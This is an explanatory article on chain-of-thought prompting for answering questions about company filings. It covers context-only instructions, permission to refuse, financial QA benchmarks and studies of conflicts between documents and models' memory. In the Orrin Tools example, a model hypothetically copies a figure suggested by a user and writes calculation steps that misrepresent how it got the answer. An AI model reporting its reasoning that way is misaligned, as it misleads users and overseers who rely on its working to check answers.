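# Chain-of-thought prompting for question answering on financial filings, with answers limited to the document and refusal permitted

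## Questions about company filings and the three instructions in the prompt

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a language model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. One use is answering questions about company filings, the reports that a listed company must submit to its regulator. Prompts for this task often also tell the model to answer only from the supplied text and to say so when that text does not settle the question. A prompt with all three instructions might read: "Using only the pages below, answer the question. Work through it step by step before you give a figure. If the pages do not let you answer, say so."

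The context is the set of pages included in the prompt. "Refusal" here means a statement that those pages do not answer the question, not the turning down of a harmful request.

### What a filing contains and why it is hard to question

Most US public companies must file a 10-K every year with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The SEC's guide for investors, *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, lists the report's items in the order that SEC rules require. Item 1 describes the business, and Item 1A describes the risks it faces. In Item 7, management gives its own account of the year. Item 8 contains the audited financial statements (income statement, balance sheet, cash flows, stockholders' equity) and the notes that explain them. The 10-Q is a similar but shorter report, due after each of the first three fiscal quarters. It may become optional, as the SEC's *Semiannual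 Reporting* (2026) proposes letting companies file a half-yearly Form 10-S instead. This was still a proposal in late November 2026, and a group of Wharton professors was arguing against it in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026).

Most of the trouble for a language model comes from the tables. In its 10-Q for the quarter that ended on April 30, NVIDIA (2023) reported revenue of "7,192" next to "8,288". The scale, millions of dollars, is in a line above the table, and the column headings show that the first number is for the current quarter and the second is for the same quarter a year earlier. Interest expense appears as "(66)" and "(68)" because accountants put deductions in brackets. A model has to get the scale, the column and the sign right before it does any arithmetic.

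The unit can also appear outside the table. *TAT-QA* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with reference answers) in which a model must answer from a table and the paragraphs around it. Nearly a third of its 16,552 questions need both. In one example, the question is what share of Microsoft's 2019 revenue came from its commercial cloud business. The table gives total revenue as 125,843, in millions, and a paragraph below it gives cloud revenue as $38.1 billion. The right answer is 30.28%, but dividing the two numbers as printed gives 0.03%. Zhu and colleagues found the problem common enough that they gave their own model a separate component just to predict the scale.

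Some questions require figures that a filing doesn't print. In *FinQA*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) ask a model to answer a calculation question about a single report page by producing the sequence of operations that leads to the result. Eleven finance professionals wrote the 8,281 questions. Division makes up 45% of the operations because analysts favor ratios. Most of the calculations are short, with 59% taking one step and 8% taking three or more. Even so, crowd workers without financial training got 51% right, against 91% for experts. Crowd workers can do one-step division, so the gap suggests that much of the difficulty lies in knowing which two numbers to divide.

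Sometimes even the formula is open to argument. *SECQUE* (Ben Yoash, Brief and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 565 expert-written questions like those a working analyst handles, which involve comparing periods or companies, calculating ratios, assessing risks or drawing financial conclusions. One question is how NVIDIA's interest coverage ratio changed from 2023 to 2024. This ratio is earnings before interest and tax (EBIT) divided by interest expense, and it measures how many times over a company's profit covers its interest bill. The reference answer uses operating income as EBIT and gets 32,972 / 257 = 128.3 for 2024, up from 4,224 / 262 = 16.1 for 2023.

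EBIT can mean operating income, but it can also mean income before tax with interest expense added back, which includes interest the company earned. For the April 2023 quarter, the first reading gives 2,140 / 66 = 32.4 and the second gives (2,209 + 66) / 66 = 34.5. Neither figure is wrong, but 34.5 alone would look like a mistake to someone expecting 32.4. A written calculation shows where the difference comes from.

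### Evidence pages, retrieved passages or the whole filing

Somebody has to decide what goes into the context, and there are three usual ways to do it.

The most generous way to provide a filing is to give the model the evidence pages, which a human has already identified as containing the answer. SECQUE does this, with about five page-sized pieces of text per question. This tests reading and calculation separately from search, but it is unrealistic because finding the right pages is much of an analyst's work.

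The second way is retrieval, in which software cuts one or more filings into passages, searches for those that best match the question, and puts the top few into the prompt. The search may match words or compare numerical representations of meaning held in a vector store. Either method can miss the relevant passage. A rule such as "look in Item 8 for the financial statements" would also fail on the NVIDIA question above, because SECQUE lists the source of those figures as Item 15, on page 50.

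The third way is to put in the whole filing and let the model find the relevant passage. Islam, Kannappan and colleagues compared all three in *FinanceBench*. Their benchmark consists of questions an analyst would ask about one company's filings, from looking up a reported figure to judging whether margins have held steady. Some of the filings ran to 250 pages, too long for the models of 2023, so the researchers kept only about the first 100,000 tokens of those (a token is a word or part of one). GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model of that year, still did much better with the whole filing than with retrieved passages.

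Retrieval has remained a weak point in more recent tests. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asks models to explain details within one filing, compare companies, and follow one company across several years. Fin-R1, an open model tuned for finance, answered 57% of the single-filing questions correctly when given the right passage. With retrieved passages, it answered at most 11% correctly on a random sample of 500 of those questions. Jiang and colleagues blame the search more than the models. Their best search method put the right passage among its top five results only 40% of the time, and far less often for questions that compare companies. Even with all the right passages supplied, the best model (GPT-5 with web search) got 44% on the cross-company questions, while human experts got 83%. The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier.

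The choice of context also affects when the model should refuse. A question counts as unanswerable when the supplied context neither states nor implies the answer, even if the full filing contains it. For example, if the search misses the page that lists interest expense, the model should refuse a question about that figure, although any reader of the full 10-K could answer it.

### What each instruction is for

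Asking for steps helps keep the model from jumping straight to a number. If the model has to write "operating income, 2024 column, in millions" before it divides, a reader can check the column and scale against the filing. The steps also split the task into smaller, easier pieces.

The context-only instruction guards against parametric memory, which is what a model retains from training. Large companies' results appear all over the web, so a model may well produce a revenue figure for Microsoft without using the supplied text. That figure could be for the wrong year, predate a restatement, or come from a press release that defined revenue differently. It could also be right, but the user couldn't tell from the supplied text.

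Permission to refuse guards against invented answers. A question such as "What was the interest coverage ratio in 2024?" presupposes that an answer exists, and a model that treats every question as answerable will make up a plausible answer when the filing doesn't support one.

The clauses also depend on one another. If a model is told to use only the text, but not what to do when the text lacks the answer, it has no acceptable response to an unanswerable question. Permission to refuse isn't enough on its own either, because the model may still answer from memory.

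Developers recommend much of this themselves. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for people who build on the company's Claude models, advises them in its November 2026 wording to give the model explicit permission to admit that it does not know. The sample prompt asks for an analysis of a report on a possible acquisition and supplies a sentence for the model to use if the report lacks the necessary information. The guide also recommends explicitly telling the model to use the provided documents and not its general knowledge. For documents above 20,000 tokens, which would include many 10-Ks, it suggests having the model first copy out relevant passages word for word and then work from those quotations. It also suggests having the model look for a supporting quotation for each claim after drafting, and withdraw any claim for which it finds none.

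For stepwise reasoning, the guide tells developers to turn on the model's built-in thinking, using a setting that displays a summary of it. It advises them to review the summary when an answer looks wrong, because it may reveal faulty logic or a bad assumption. The guide does not tell them to write "think step by step" into the prompt.

In its guide, Anthropic recommends letting a model say "I don't know", and writes that this can "drastically reduce false information". The guide gives no measurements for this or any of its other techniques, so it is weak evidence of how well they work.

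### Correct, wrong and refused

A single accuracy figure doesn't separate wrong answers from refusals, and the difference matters to anyone who acts on the answers. Islam and colleagues labelled each response by hand as correct, incorrect or a failure to answer, using the last label only when the model explicitly stated that it lacked the right information. They argue that a refusal is usually better than a wrong answer because it misleads nobody. That seems right, but a refusal is still a mistake, called a false refusal, when the context contains the answer. A model that produced enough false refusals would avoid misleading people but would be useless to them.

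Some questions in FinanceBench ask about a quantity that does not suit the company, such as the gross margin of a financial services firm. The reference answer explains that the question is not relevant to that company. This explanation is an answer, but a hasty grader could easily count it as a refusal.

The labels also differ between benchmarks. Fin-RATE has a "failure" label as well, but Jiang and colleagues apply it to responses that are off-topic, irrelevant or empty, so their failure counts are not refusal rates. SECQUE grades answers as incorrect, partially correct or correct, with no separate grade for a refusal.

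### Two senses of "faithful"

Researchers call an answer faithful in two different senses, and an answer can be faithful in either sense without being faithful in the other. Source faithfulness is the degree to which the supplied context supports the claims in the answer. Islam and colleagues use the word this way when they describe hallucinations as output unfaithful to the given source. They considered wrong answers particularly worrying when they looked coherent and well justified, sometimes with extensive calculations and reasoning steps, because such answers are harder to catch. Reasoning faithfulness is the degree to which the written steps reflect what actually produced the answer.

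Orrin Tools, an invented company, reports operating income of 84,000 and interest expense of 12,000 for 2025, and 60,000 and 10,000 for 2024, all in thousands of dollars. A user pastes in the income statement, asks for the 2025 interest coverage ratio, and mentions that a colleague got 7.0. The model writes that 84,000 / 12,000 = 7.0. Every number is on the page and the division is correct, so source faithfulness is perfect. But suppose the model took 7.0 from the colleague's remark and then found a division to match. The written steps would then misrepresent how it reached the answer. If the colleague had said 6.0, the model would have used the 2024 figures and written 60,000 / 10,000 = 6.0 just as confidently.

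Now suppose nobody mentions a colleague, and the pasted page ends before the interest line. The model writes that the page gives no interest expense, that it has a figure of 12,000 from its training data, and that the ratio is therefore 7.0. If the model really reached the number this way, its reasoning is faithful. The answer is also correct, but the context does not support it, so under a context-only instruction the model should have refused.

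The second kind of faithfulness is much harder to check than the first, which anyone with the page can verify. In the example of the colleague's remark, nothing in the answer looks wrong, and existing grading rules would not detect the problem. Chen and colleagues noticed that models sometimes get the right result by chance, so they score the written calculation as well as the final number. FinanceBench counts a right answer as incorrect if its logic contradicts the evidence. Both rules compare the steps with a reference solution, and the division of 84,000 by 12,000 would pass both. Reading the summarized thinking, as Anthropic advises developers to do, helps find the cause of an error only if both the thinking and the summary reflect what produced the answer.

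## How stepwise reasoning gets from a filing to an answer

The written steps for a ratio question nearly always follow the same order, whether or not they reflect how the model produced the answer. The model chooses a formula, finds the line items for it, picks the period, settles units and signs, does the arithmetic and states the result. It can make a mistake at any step, and most mistakes give a number that looks reasonable.

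### Working the NVIDIA question

SECQUE's question about how NVIDIA's interest coverage ratio changed from 2023 to 2024 is a good one to work through, because the page has so many tempting wrong numbers on it. Ben Yoash and colleagues supply the income statement from the 10-K for the year that ended on January 28, 2024. These are the lines that matter, in millions of dollars, with the ones that go into the ratio first:

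| | Year to Jan 28, 2024 | Year to Jan 29, 2023 | Year to Jan 30, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating income | 32,972 | 4,224 | 10,041 |
| Interest expense | (257) | (262) | (236) |
| Income before income tax | 33,818 | 4,181 | 9,941 |
| Interest income | 866 | 267 | 29 |
| Other, net | 237 | (48) | 107 |

The formula comes first because it determines which lines to look for. The statement has no line called EBIT, so the model has to use either operating income or income before tax plus interest expense. Operating income, which the reference answer uses, gives 32,972 / 257 = 128.3 for fiscal 2024, about eight times the 16.1 for fiscal 2023. Income before tax plus interest expense gives 34,075 / 257 = 132.6 for fiscal 2024 and 17.0 for fiscal 2023. The two numerators for fiscal 2024 differ by 1,103, which is NVIDIA's 866 of interest income plus 237 of other income.

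A careful analyst might object to both methods because NVIDIA's operating expenses for fiscal 2023 included an acquisition termination cost of 1,353. Treating that cost as a one-off, the analyst would add it back, get 5,577 / 262 = 21.3 for that year, and report a sixfold rise. Ben Yoash and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions have more than one correct calculation, but the benchmark stores only one reference answer for each question.

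Mistakes about the period are harder to defend. NVIDIA's fiscal 2024 covers nearly all of calendar 2023, and the columns are labeled only with closing dates. A model that reads one column too far to the right will report a steep fall, from 42.5 (10,041 / 236) to 16.1, when the ratio actually rose steeply. A model that divides the earlier year's profit by the later year's interest gets 4,224 / 257 = 16.4, which is so close to the correct 16.1 that a reader would have no reason to question it without seeing the inputs.

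Both figures are in millions, so the units cancel. They wouldn't if the model took interest expense from a table in thousands. A model that treats the brackets around 257 as a minus sign will report coverage of −128.3 times instead of 128.3 times. Since the question is about a change, the answer also needs the coverage for the comparison period.

With the working in front of them, readers can tell within seconds that 132.6 comes from another definition and 42.5 from the wrong year.

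The choice of formula matters even more when software has to search for the lines. *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (Nguyen, Annunziata and colleagues, 2024) shows two systems responding to a FinanceBench question about Verizon's quick ratio, which compares a company's most liquid assets with its current liabilities. One system searched once and replied that the context lacked the necessary information. The other worked in a loop, breaking the question into smaller ones and searching for each. It set out the formula as cash plus net receivables over current liabilities, found the three figures, and got (2,605 + 24,506) / 50,171 = 0.54. The example shows how a formula can turn a vague search into three specific ones, but it doesn't isolate the effect of writing steps, because it is a single case that the researchers picked and the loop also had extra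 searches.

### Why writing the steps can help

A language model writes one token at a time, and everything it has written so far becomes part of the input for the next token. In symbols, the probability of a response y1 … yn to a prompt x is

P(y1 … yn | x) = P(y1 | x) × P(y2 | x, y1) × … × P(yn | x, y1 … yn−1)

If the prompt asks for only the ratio, the first output token, y1, is already the start of the answer, perhaps "128". To get it right, the model has to choose the formula, find both lines in the filing, pick the column and estimate the quotient in the single round of computation that produces that token. If the model writes out the steps first, the text just before the answer is "32,972 / 257 =", and only the division remains.

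Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight solved problems into the prompt, each with a few sentences of working before the answer, and the model imitated the pattern without being told to reason. On GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems, this more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models they tried. The instruction to think step by step, with no examples, dates from the same year.

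Their paper also tests other explanations for the gain. To check whether the model merely benefits from producing more tokens before answering, they had it write a row of dots as long as the equation it needed. Accuracy stayed about where it was without steps. To check whether the steps just help the model recall relevant knowledge, they had it write its reasoning after the answer, which also made almost no difference. Writing only the equation did little for GSM8K but helped on problems of one or two steps. These results suggest that both the content of the steps and their position before the answer matter.

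The same mechanism carries mistakes forward, because later steps use them as input. Once a model has wrongly written "operating income, fiscal 2024: 4,224", it is likely to use that figure in later steps, and a correct division afterwards makes the wrong result look more reliable. The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of steps. If a model gets each of six steps right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all six right only 74% of the time.

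Writing out steps can make a weak model's answers worse. Wei and colleagues found that smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, and that the method helped only once models reached around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). By 2025, however, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were gaining a great deal from written steps.

Arithmetic was the other weak point of the early models. Mavi, Saparov and Zhao (2023), in *Retrieval-Augmented Chain-of-Thought in Semi-structured Domains*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on 200 FinQA questions. It set up a correct calculation for 68.0% but reached the correct answer for only 52.5%. They attribute the gap to arithmetic errors, and a calculator would have closed most of it.

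### Letting a computer do the arithmetic

The obvious remedy is to have the model write the calculation as a short program and let a computer run it. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, did this with Python. For the NVIDIA question the program might be:

```
operating_income_2024 = 32972
interest_expense_2024 = 257
coverage_2024 = operating_income_2024 / interest_expense_2024
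```

The model still has to choose the formula and copy the right figures, but it no longer has to divide. The experiments mostly used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, with a few solved examples in the prompt. On three financial benchmarks it got these percentages right (ConvFinQA turns FinQA's questions into conversations):

| | Answer only | Written steps | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
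| FinQA | 25.6 | 40.4 | 64.5 |
| ConvFinQA | 40.0 | 45.6 | 64.6 |
| TAT-QA | 55.0 | 61.4 | 69.0 |

Written steps helped on all three datasets, and programs helped more. The gap was large on FinQA, even though the researchers scored written steps more leniently there, accepting answers within 0.1% of the reference. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to miscalculation with large numbers, which are common in filings. GPT-4 did better at everything, but programs still led on FinQA, with 74.0% against 58.2% for written steps.

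Replacing the program's descriptive variable names with a, b and c lowered the FinQA score by 3 points. Asking for a single equation instead of a sequence of lines lowered it by 6 points, compared with 26 on GSM8K. The smaller drop on FinQA is consistent with most of its calculations taking one step, which leaves less to break down.

A program that does the arithmetic perfectly will still give a wrong answer if the model copies the wrong figure into it. In a review of 198 answers marked wrong on TAT-QA's calculation questions, 47% had wrong values, 33% had wrong logic, 15% had both, and 5% were actually correct. Wrong inputs, such as a figure from the wrong row or column, were therefore involved in 62% of the cases.

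Questions on whole filings are harder still. *DocMath-Eval* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2023) compared written steps with programs across 48 models, the newest from 2024. Its hardest questions come from complete 10-Ks and 10-Qs with a median of 46 tables, and the model receives only the ten passages that a search ranks highest. On these questions, GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, got 36.7% right with written steps and 41.0% with programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 40.0% and 44.0%. Two chartered financial analysts averaged 76%. On short questions about a single table, GPT-4o got 86.0% with steps and 84.0% with programs, not far below the 91% reported for experts.

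Programs did not help models that couldn't write working code. Qwen2-72B, an open model from Alibaba, averaged 52.4% with written steps and 16.4% with programs.

Zhao and colleagues also sorted 100 wrong answers that the older GPT-3.5 gave to the hardest questions. In 39 the search failed to find the right evidence, in 28 the model miscalculated, and in 16 it misread a table. Even when the researchers gave GPT-4o the right passages, its score with written steps rose only from 36.7% to 42.0%.

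Despite its size, the benchmark provides limited evidence about the value of steps, because every model wrote either steps or a program and none answered directly. Some of its questions are also easier than those a real analyst would ask. Annotators added the expected scale, such as "in billions", to the questions adapted from older benchmarks, which removed a common source of error.

The advantage of programs was already shrinking in tests of stronger models. Zhang, Cao and Liao (2025), in *XFINBENCH*, gave 18 models calculation problems derived from graduate finance textbooks. On the problems without tables, and with a small error allowed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 46.9% with steps and 47.5% with programs. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scored 62.0% with steps and only 51.4% with programs. o1 may no longer have needed help with arithmetic, or writing a program may have interfered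 with its usual reasoning, but the scores aren't enough to tell which. It still had trouble with precision. Without the allowance for error, its score with steps fell to 34.2%, and Zhang and colleagues name rounding during the calculation as a main cause of wrong answers.

### Giving the model an expert's outline

The instruction "Think step by step" leaves the choice of steps to the model. An analyst could instead write the steps into the prompt, and *FinCoT* (Nitarach, Sirichotedumrong and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this idea. It used nine outlines of how an expert works through a type of finance problem, one each for areas such as financial reporting, derivatives and economics. An AI research tool gathered the material and people with financial training checked it, which took about two hours of expert effort per area. Each outline is a flowchart written in Mermaid, a plain-text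 notation for diagrams that a language model can read.

The test consisted of 1,032 multiple-choice questions in the style of the exams for chartered financial analysts. Nitarach and colleagues compared four prompts: the question alone, a general request for steps, a request for steps inside marked sections, and marked sections plus all the outlines. These are the percentages correct for five of the nine models:

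| | Question alone | General request | Marked sections | With outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 63.2 | 72.6 | 78.5 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.1 | 67.8 | 70.4 | 62.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52.8 | 77.8 | 76.7 | 75.6 |
| DianJin-R1-7B | 78.4 | 67.7 | 68.8 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3-8B with thinking on | 88.2 | 89.1 | 88.2 | 87.2 |

Qwen3-8B-Base, in the first row, gained 17 points, but 15 of those came before outlines were added to the prompt. The outlines mainly shortened its output, from an average of about 3,420 tokens to 380. For Qwen2.5-7B, which also had no training in following instructions, the full set of outlines erased half the gain from writing steps. A single outline lowered its score much less, and with the one for financial reporting it scored 69.3%. DianJin-R1, a reasoning model tuned for finance, was the exception, because both plain requests for steps lowered its score sharply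 and the outlines did not.

These numbers may not carry over to filings. An exam question is short and comes with answer options, whereas much of the work on a filing is finding the right two numbers among hundreds. An outline might help more on filings, by prompting the model to check the column heading or look for a one-off charge, or it might do nothing for a model that already checks. Nitarach and colleagues didn't test this.

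### When asking for steps brings little

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons of stepwise with direct answers from 110 papers. Stepwise answers scored an average of 14.2 points higher on symbol manipulation, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy went from 56.1% to 56.8%. They also ran 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the response.

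That's encouraging for coverage ratios but much less so for the rest of a 10-K. Of SECQUE's 565 questions, 188 ask for ratios, but 85 ask about risk factors, where the model has to read and summarize several paragraphs of prose. A question about how climate change might affect Coca-Cola, for example, has no equals sign. Stepwise reasoning may not help much with combining facts either. On MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require several linked facts, Sprague and colleagues found no overall improvement.

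One study tested which part of a calculation benefits from stepwise reasoning. Models first wrote a formal plan, then either answered straight from it, worked through it in writing, or passed it to software to execute. On many of the datasets, having a plan accounted for little of the improvement. Working through it in writing helped much more, and using the software usually gave the best results. If this carries over to filings, the instruction to reason step by step would help most with arithmetic, which software can do anyway, and less with deciding which figure to divide by which.

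The case for telling a model to reason step by step is weaker still for newer models, because many of them already write out steps whenever a problem seems to need them. In 2024, Sprague and colleagues described this as the default behavior of ChatGPT and Llama 3.1. Adding the instruction to SECQUE's simplest prompt slightly lowered accuracy for most models. The instruction also uses more time and tokens, and it can make answers less consistent, so that a model occasionally misses a question it would otherwise have got right.

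Asking reasoning models to work in steps barely improves their accuracy. In the FinCoT results, Qwen3-8B with thinking turned on answered only nine more of 1,032 questions correctly when the prompt included a general request for steps.

### What the instruction still does for a reasoning model

Anthropic's preference for built-in thinking over the old phrase fits these results. But a prompt can still control how much working appears in the answer. A reasoning model may produce thousands of tokens of hidden thinking and then return only "128.3". Anyone who wants to check that figure has to ask for the formula, the line names, the column heading, the scale and the division.

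The model does most of its reasoning before it starts writing the visible answer, so asking it to show its steps there is more a request for a report than a request to think. The visible steps probably add little accuracy. Wei and colleagues saw no gain in a similar situation, when the reasoning came after the answer. The steps help the reader, provided they truthfully report how the model reached its answer.

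It may also be better to specify what the model should show rather than how it should reason. The outlines lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by about a point with thinking on, and Nitarach and colleagues suspect that outside guidance can conflict with routines a model learned in training. The instruction "First find operating income, then divide" carries some of that risk, while "State which definition of EBIT you used" carries little. The first instruction also rules out the pre-tax reading without telling anyone that there was a choice.

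### How accurate models are in 2026

The scores from 2022 to 2024 are out of date. By 2024 GPT-4o was already close to expert level on short questions about one table, so the more informative tests now use long documents or give the model an analyst's whole task.

*CorpFin* (2026), from the model-evaluation company Vals AI, tests understanding of long credit agreements, which are loan contracts that pose a reading problem similar to that of 10-Ks. In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 led with 73.19%, less than two points ahead of the models in second and third place. Vals AI has stopped running new models on the benchmark because performance has leveled off. A plateau at 73% is strange, and may mean that the remaining questions are very hard or that some of the reference answers are as debatable as SECQUE's choice of EBIT.

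Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026), in which models carry out tasks over many steps, comes closest to a current test of analyst work. On October 29, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.40%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 58.88%. According to AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026), a software vendor's guide for buyers, the benchmark gives partial credit, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that about two-thirds of the answers were fully correct. The guide lists a top score of 60.60% at the end of August, so the best result rose by almost five points in two months. On the earlier version, Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 led with 64.37% in June, but the two versions may differ in difficulty, so comparing their top scores doesn't measure progress.

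None of these tests matches the simpler task of answering one question from pages already in the prompt. Accuracy on that task should be higher, since the model doesn't have to find the pages. Comparing companies is still the hard part. GPT-5 fell far short of experts at this in Fin-RATE, though that model is now more than a year old.

More reasoning doesn't reliably improve the score either. On Finance Agent v2, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.59%, using about 1.96 million tokens, 33 minutes and $9.03 per task. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 58.90% with half the tokens, in under six minutes and for 74 cents per task.

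## Answering only from the supplied document

An accuracy score doesn't show whether a model took its answer from the document. A model that divides NVIDIA's operating income by its interest expense gets 128.3 whether it read both figures in the document or remembered them from training.

A context-only instruction can't sensibly forbid all use of memory, because the model needs memory to know what EBIT is or that brackets mark a deduction. The user wants facts about the company to come from the supplied text, while knowledge of language, accounting and arithmetic can come from training. Some facts fall in between, such as that NVIDIA's fiscal year ends in January, which is a fact about the company but also helps the model read the column headings.

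### Why the prompt cannot enforce it

The probability of a response depends on the prompt x and the model's parameters θ. The instruction "use only the pages below" is part of x. Whatever the model learned about NVIDIA in training is in θ, mixed in with its knowledge of English and accounting, and the model uses θ to compute every token. The instruction can make a recalled figure less likely to appear, but it can't remove the figure from θ.

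How much a model can recall depends on the company. In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked models for the annual revenue of US-listed companies without giving them any document. The full set had 197,011 questions about 17,621 companies, for the years 1980 to 2022. Counting any figure within 10% as right, Llama-3-70B gave the right 2017 revenue for 54% of companies and the right 1995 revenue for only 6%. A tenfold increase in a company's market value multiplied the model's odds of a right answer by about 2.7. It also multiplied the odds of a wrong figure by about 1.2, because the model was more likely to give a number.

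These are older models, but the pattern matters for filings. Memory is most likely to interfere with questions about large companies, which people ask about most, and a recalled figure may be close but wrong. If a 10-K came out after the model's training ended, its current-year figures are new to the model, but the prior-year figures beside them may not be. Those prior-year figures can differ from the memorized ones even in an unaltered filing, for example when a company restates an earlier year or adjusts past earnings per share after a stock split.

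### Changing a figure to see whether the answer follows

A tester can check whether a model used the document or its training data by changing a figure in the document. For example, if the tester changes NVIDIA's interest expense for fiscal 2024 from 257 to 527, interest coverage should fall from 128.3 to 32,972 / 527 = 62.6. If the model still answers 128.3, it presumably used the original figure from its training data.

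A careful model could also reach 128.3 from the document alone, because the edited statement no longer adds up. Operating income plus interest income, minus the new interest expense, plus other income is 33,548, but the page still shows 33,818 as income before tax. The model could work back from that total and conclude that 527 is a misprint for 257. To rule this out, the tester also has to change income before tax, either tax or net income, and earnings per share everywhere they appear in the filing.

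The grading also has to allow for the pre-tax definition of EBIT, which gives 64.7 on a consistently edited page and 65.2 on a page where only the interest line changed. Both answers follow the document. Comparing numbers is safer than having another language model grade the answers, because that model can also draw on what it learned in training. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) describes a case where GPT-4o marked an answer about toothache as incorrect, even though it matched the supplied text, because the text contained bad medical advice.

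The tester should also ask the question without the page, to check whether the model already knew that the figure was 257. If it didn't, we learn little about how it handles a conflict from seeing it follow the page. The test covers only the figure that changed, so the model could still be taking 32,972 from memory.

### Altered and missing figures in real filings

In *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (2025, revised 2026), Du and Tang tested six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, on altered figures from SEC filings. They replaced every figure needed to answer 99 questions about assets, net income and three ratios, and recomputed the answers. An answer counted only if the value and unit were right and the model cited evidence for every figure it needed. The models succeeded 99.7% of the time. When the prompt also contained the original figures,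 presented as belonging to an earlier period, another unit or a single business segment, they succeeded 99.5% of the time.

This is strong evidence that models can follow an altered figure, but the test was easier than reading a filing. Du and Tang's prompts contained only the facts needed for the answer, which averaged 14 words in their main experiment. The models had no page of similar numbers to search and hardly any totals that could contradict the new figure. With no context, they declined every question. That was the right response, but it doesn't show how many of the original figures they remembered.

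Du and Tang's main experiment used 432 questions and unaltered filings. When a keyword search supplied the passages, 57.6% of answers had the right value, but only 47.2% also had valid evidence. Incomplete citations account for 2.4 points of that gap. The other 8.0 points are answers where the models gave the right value although the passages apparently lacked a figure they needed. The models may have remembered the figure, or the passages may have contained the answer in a form that the automatic check missed, such as a rounded figure in a sentence.

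*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports a similar result. Models answering questions about annual reports mostly failed when the search had missed necessary passages, which suggests that they weren't relying on memory. They still answered 12% of these questions correctly, but that doesn't prove they used memory, because an incomplete passage sometimes contains the headline figure.

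### When models resist the document

Experiments outside finance have tested sharper conflicts between documents and models' memory. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, multiplied figures in documents about drug doses, sports records and news by factors from 0.1 to 10. Answering from memory, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg, while the original document gave 30 mg. When the researchers changed the document's figure to 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45, but when they changed it to 300 mg, it went back to 20. Across the benchmark, models followed the document less often the further its figure was from their answers from memory.

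By that measure, changing 257 to 527 is a mild test, and a scale mismatch might be a harsher one. If a table is in thousands and the model has memorized the figure in millions, the printed number will differ from the memorized one by a factor of 1,000, and the model may answer from memory instead.

Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 stayed closer to the document when prompted to follow it strictly than when invited to use its own judgment.

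The instruction appears to work much better in newer results. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models one-sentence documents that each contained a false claim, such as the wrong director of a film. When told to use only the document and no prior knowledge, all five gave the false answer practically every time across 100 questions. When given the same documents but told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6% of the time and DeepSeek V3 did so 71% of the time.

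The order of the conversation also mattered. When shown the false sentence and given neither instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the document 99% of the time. This fell to 85% when it had already answered from memory in an earlier turn, and to 72% for the best-known facts. An analyst who asks about NVIDIA's coverage before pasting in the 10-K may therefore get a less reliable reading than one who starts with the 10-K.

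Jeripity Venkata also suggests why two earlier studies disagreed. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues found that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, while in 2024 Xie and colleagues found that models followed the document about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the passages. Xie's team used fluent new ones, whereas Longpre's team swapped a single name and left the rest of the passage pointing to the original. Leaving NVIDIA's income before tax unchanged creates the same problem as Longpre's swap. The explanation is plausible, though Jeripity Venkata didn't test it directly.

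Sun and colleagues found much more resistance to contradictory passages with a harder task. They told six models to ignore their own beliefs, answer from a passage, write an explanation and then choose among four options. All six did worse when the passage contradicted their beliefs. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on implausible passages that contradicted its beliefs than on passages that matched them. Changing the strength of the instructions changed the scores but not this pattern. Repeating the passage in the prompt helped.

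When the task was only to copy a sentence from the passage, a contradiction between the passage and the model's memory made little difference. That may be why Jeripity Venkata's models did so well, since a one-sentence document leaves little to do except copy. For a filing, this result suggests that memory interferes less when a model looks up interest expense than when it draws a conclusion from that figure.

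In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, and found that even looking things up got harder. Rules written for each article kept the invented details consistent, so that parts still summed to totals and events stayed in order. A similar rule for NVIDIA would recompute income before tax whenever interest expense changed.

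Nine models answered the same questions about the original and rewritten texts. On reasoning questions whose answers had changed, their scores fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points, a significant drop for every model. Six of the nine also did significantly worse on questions that only required finding a stated fact. Yet only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions repeated the real-world answer.

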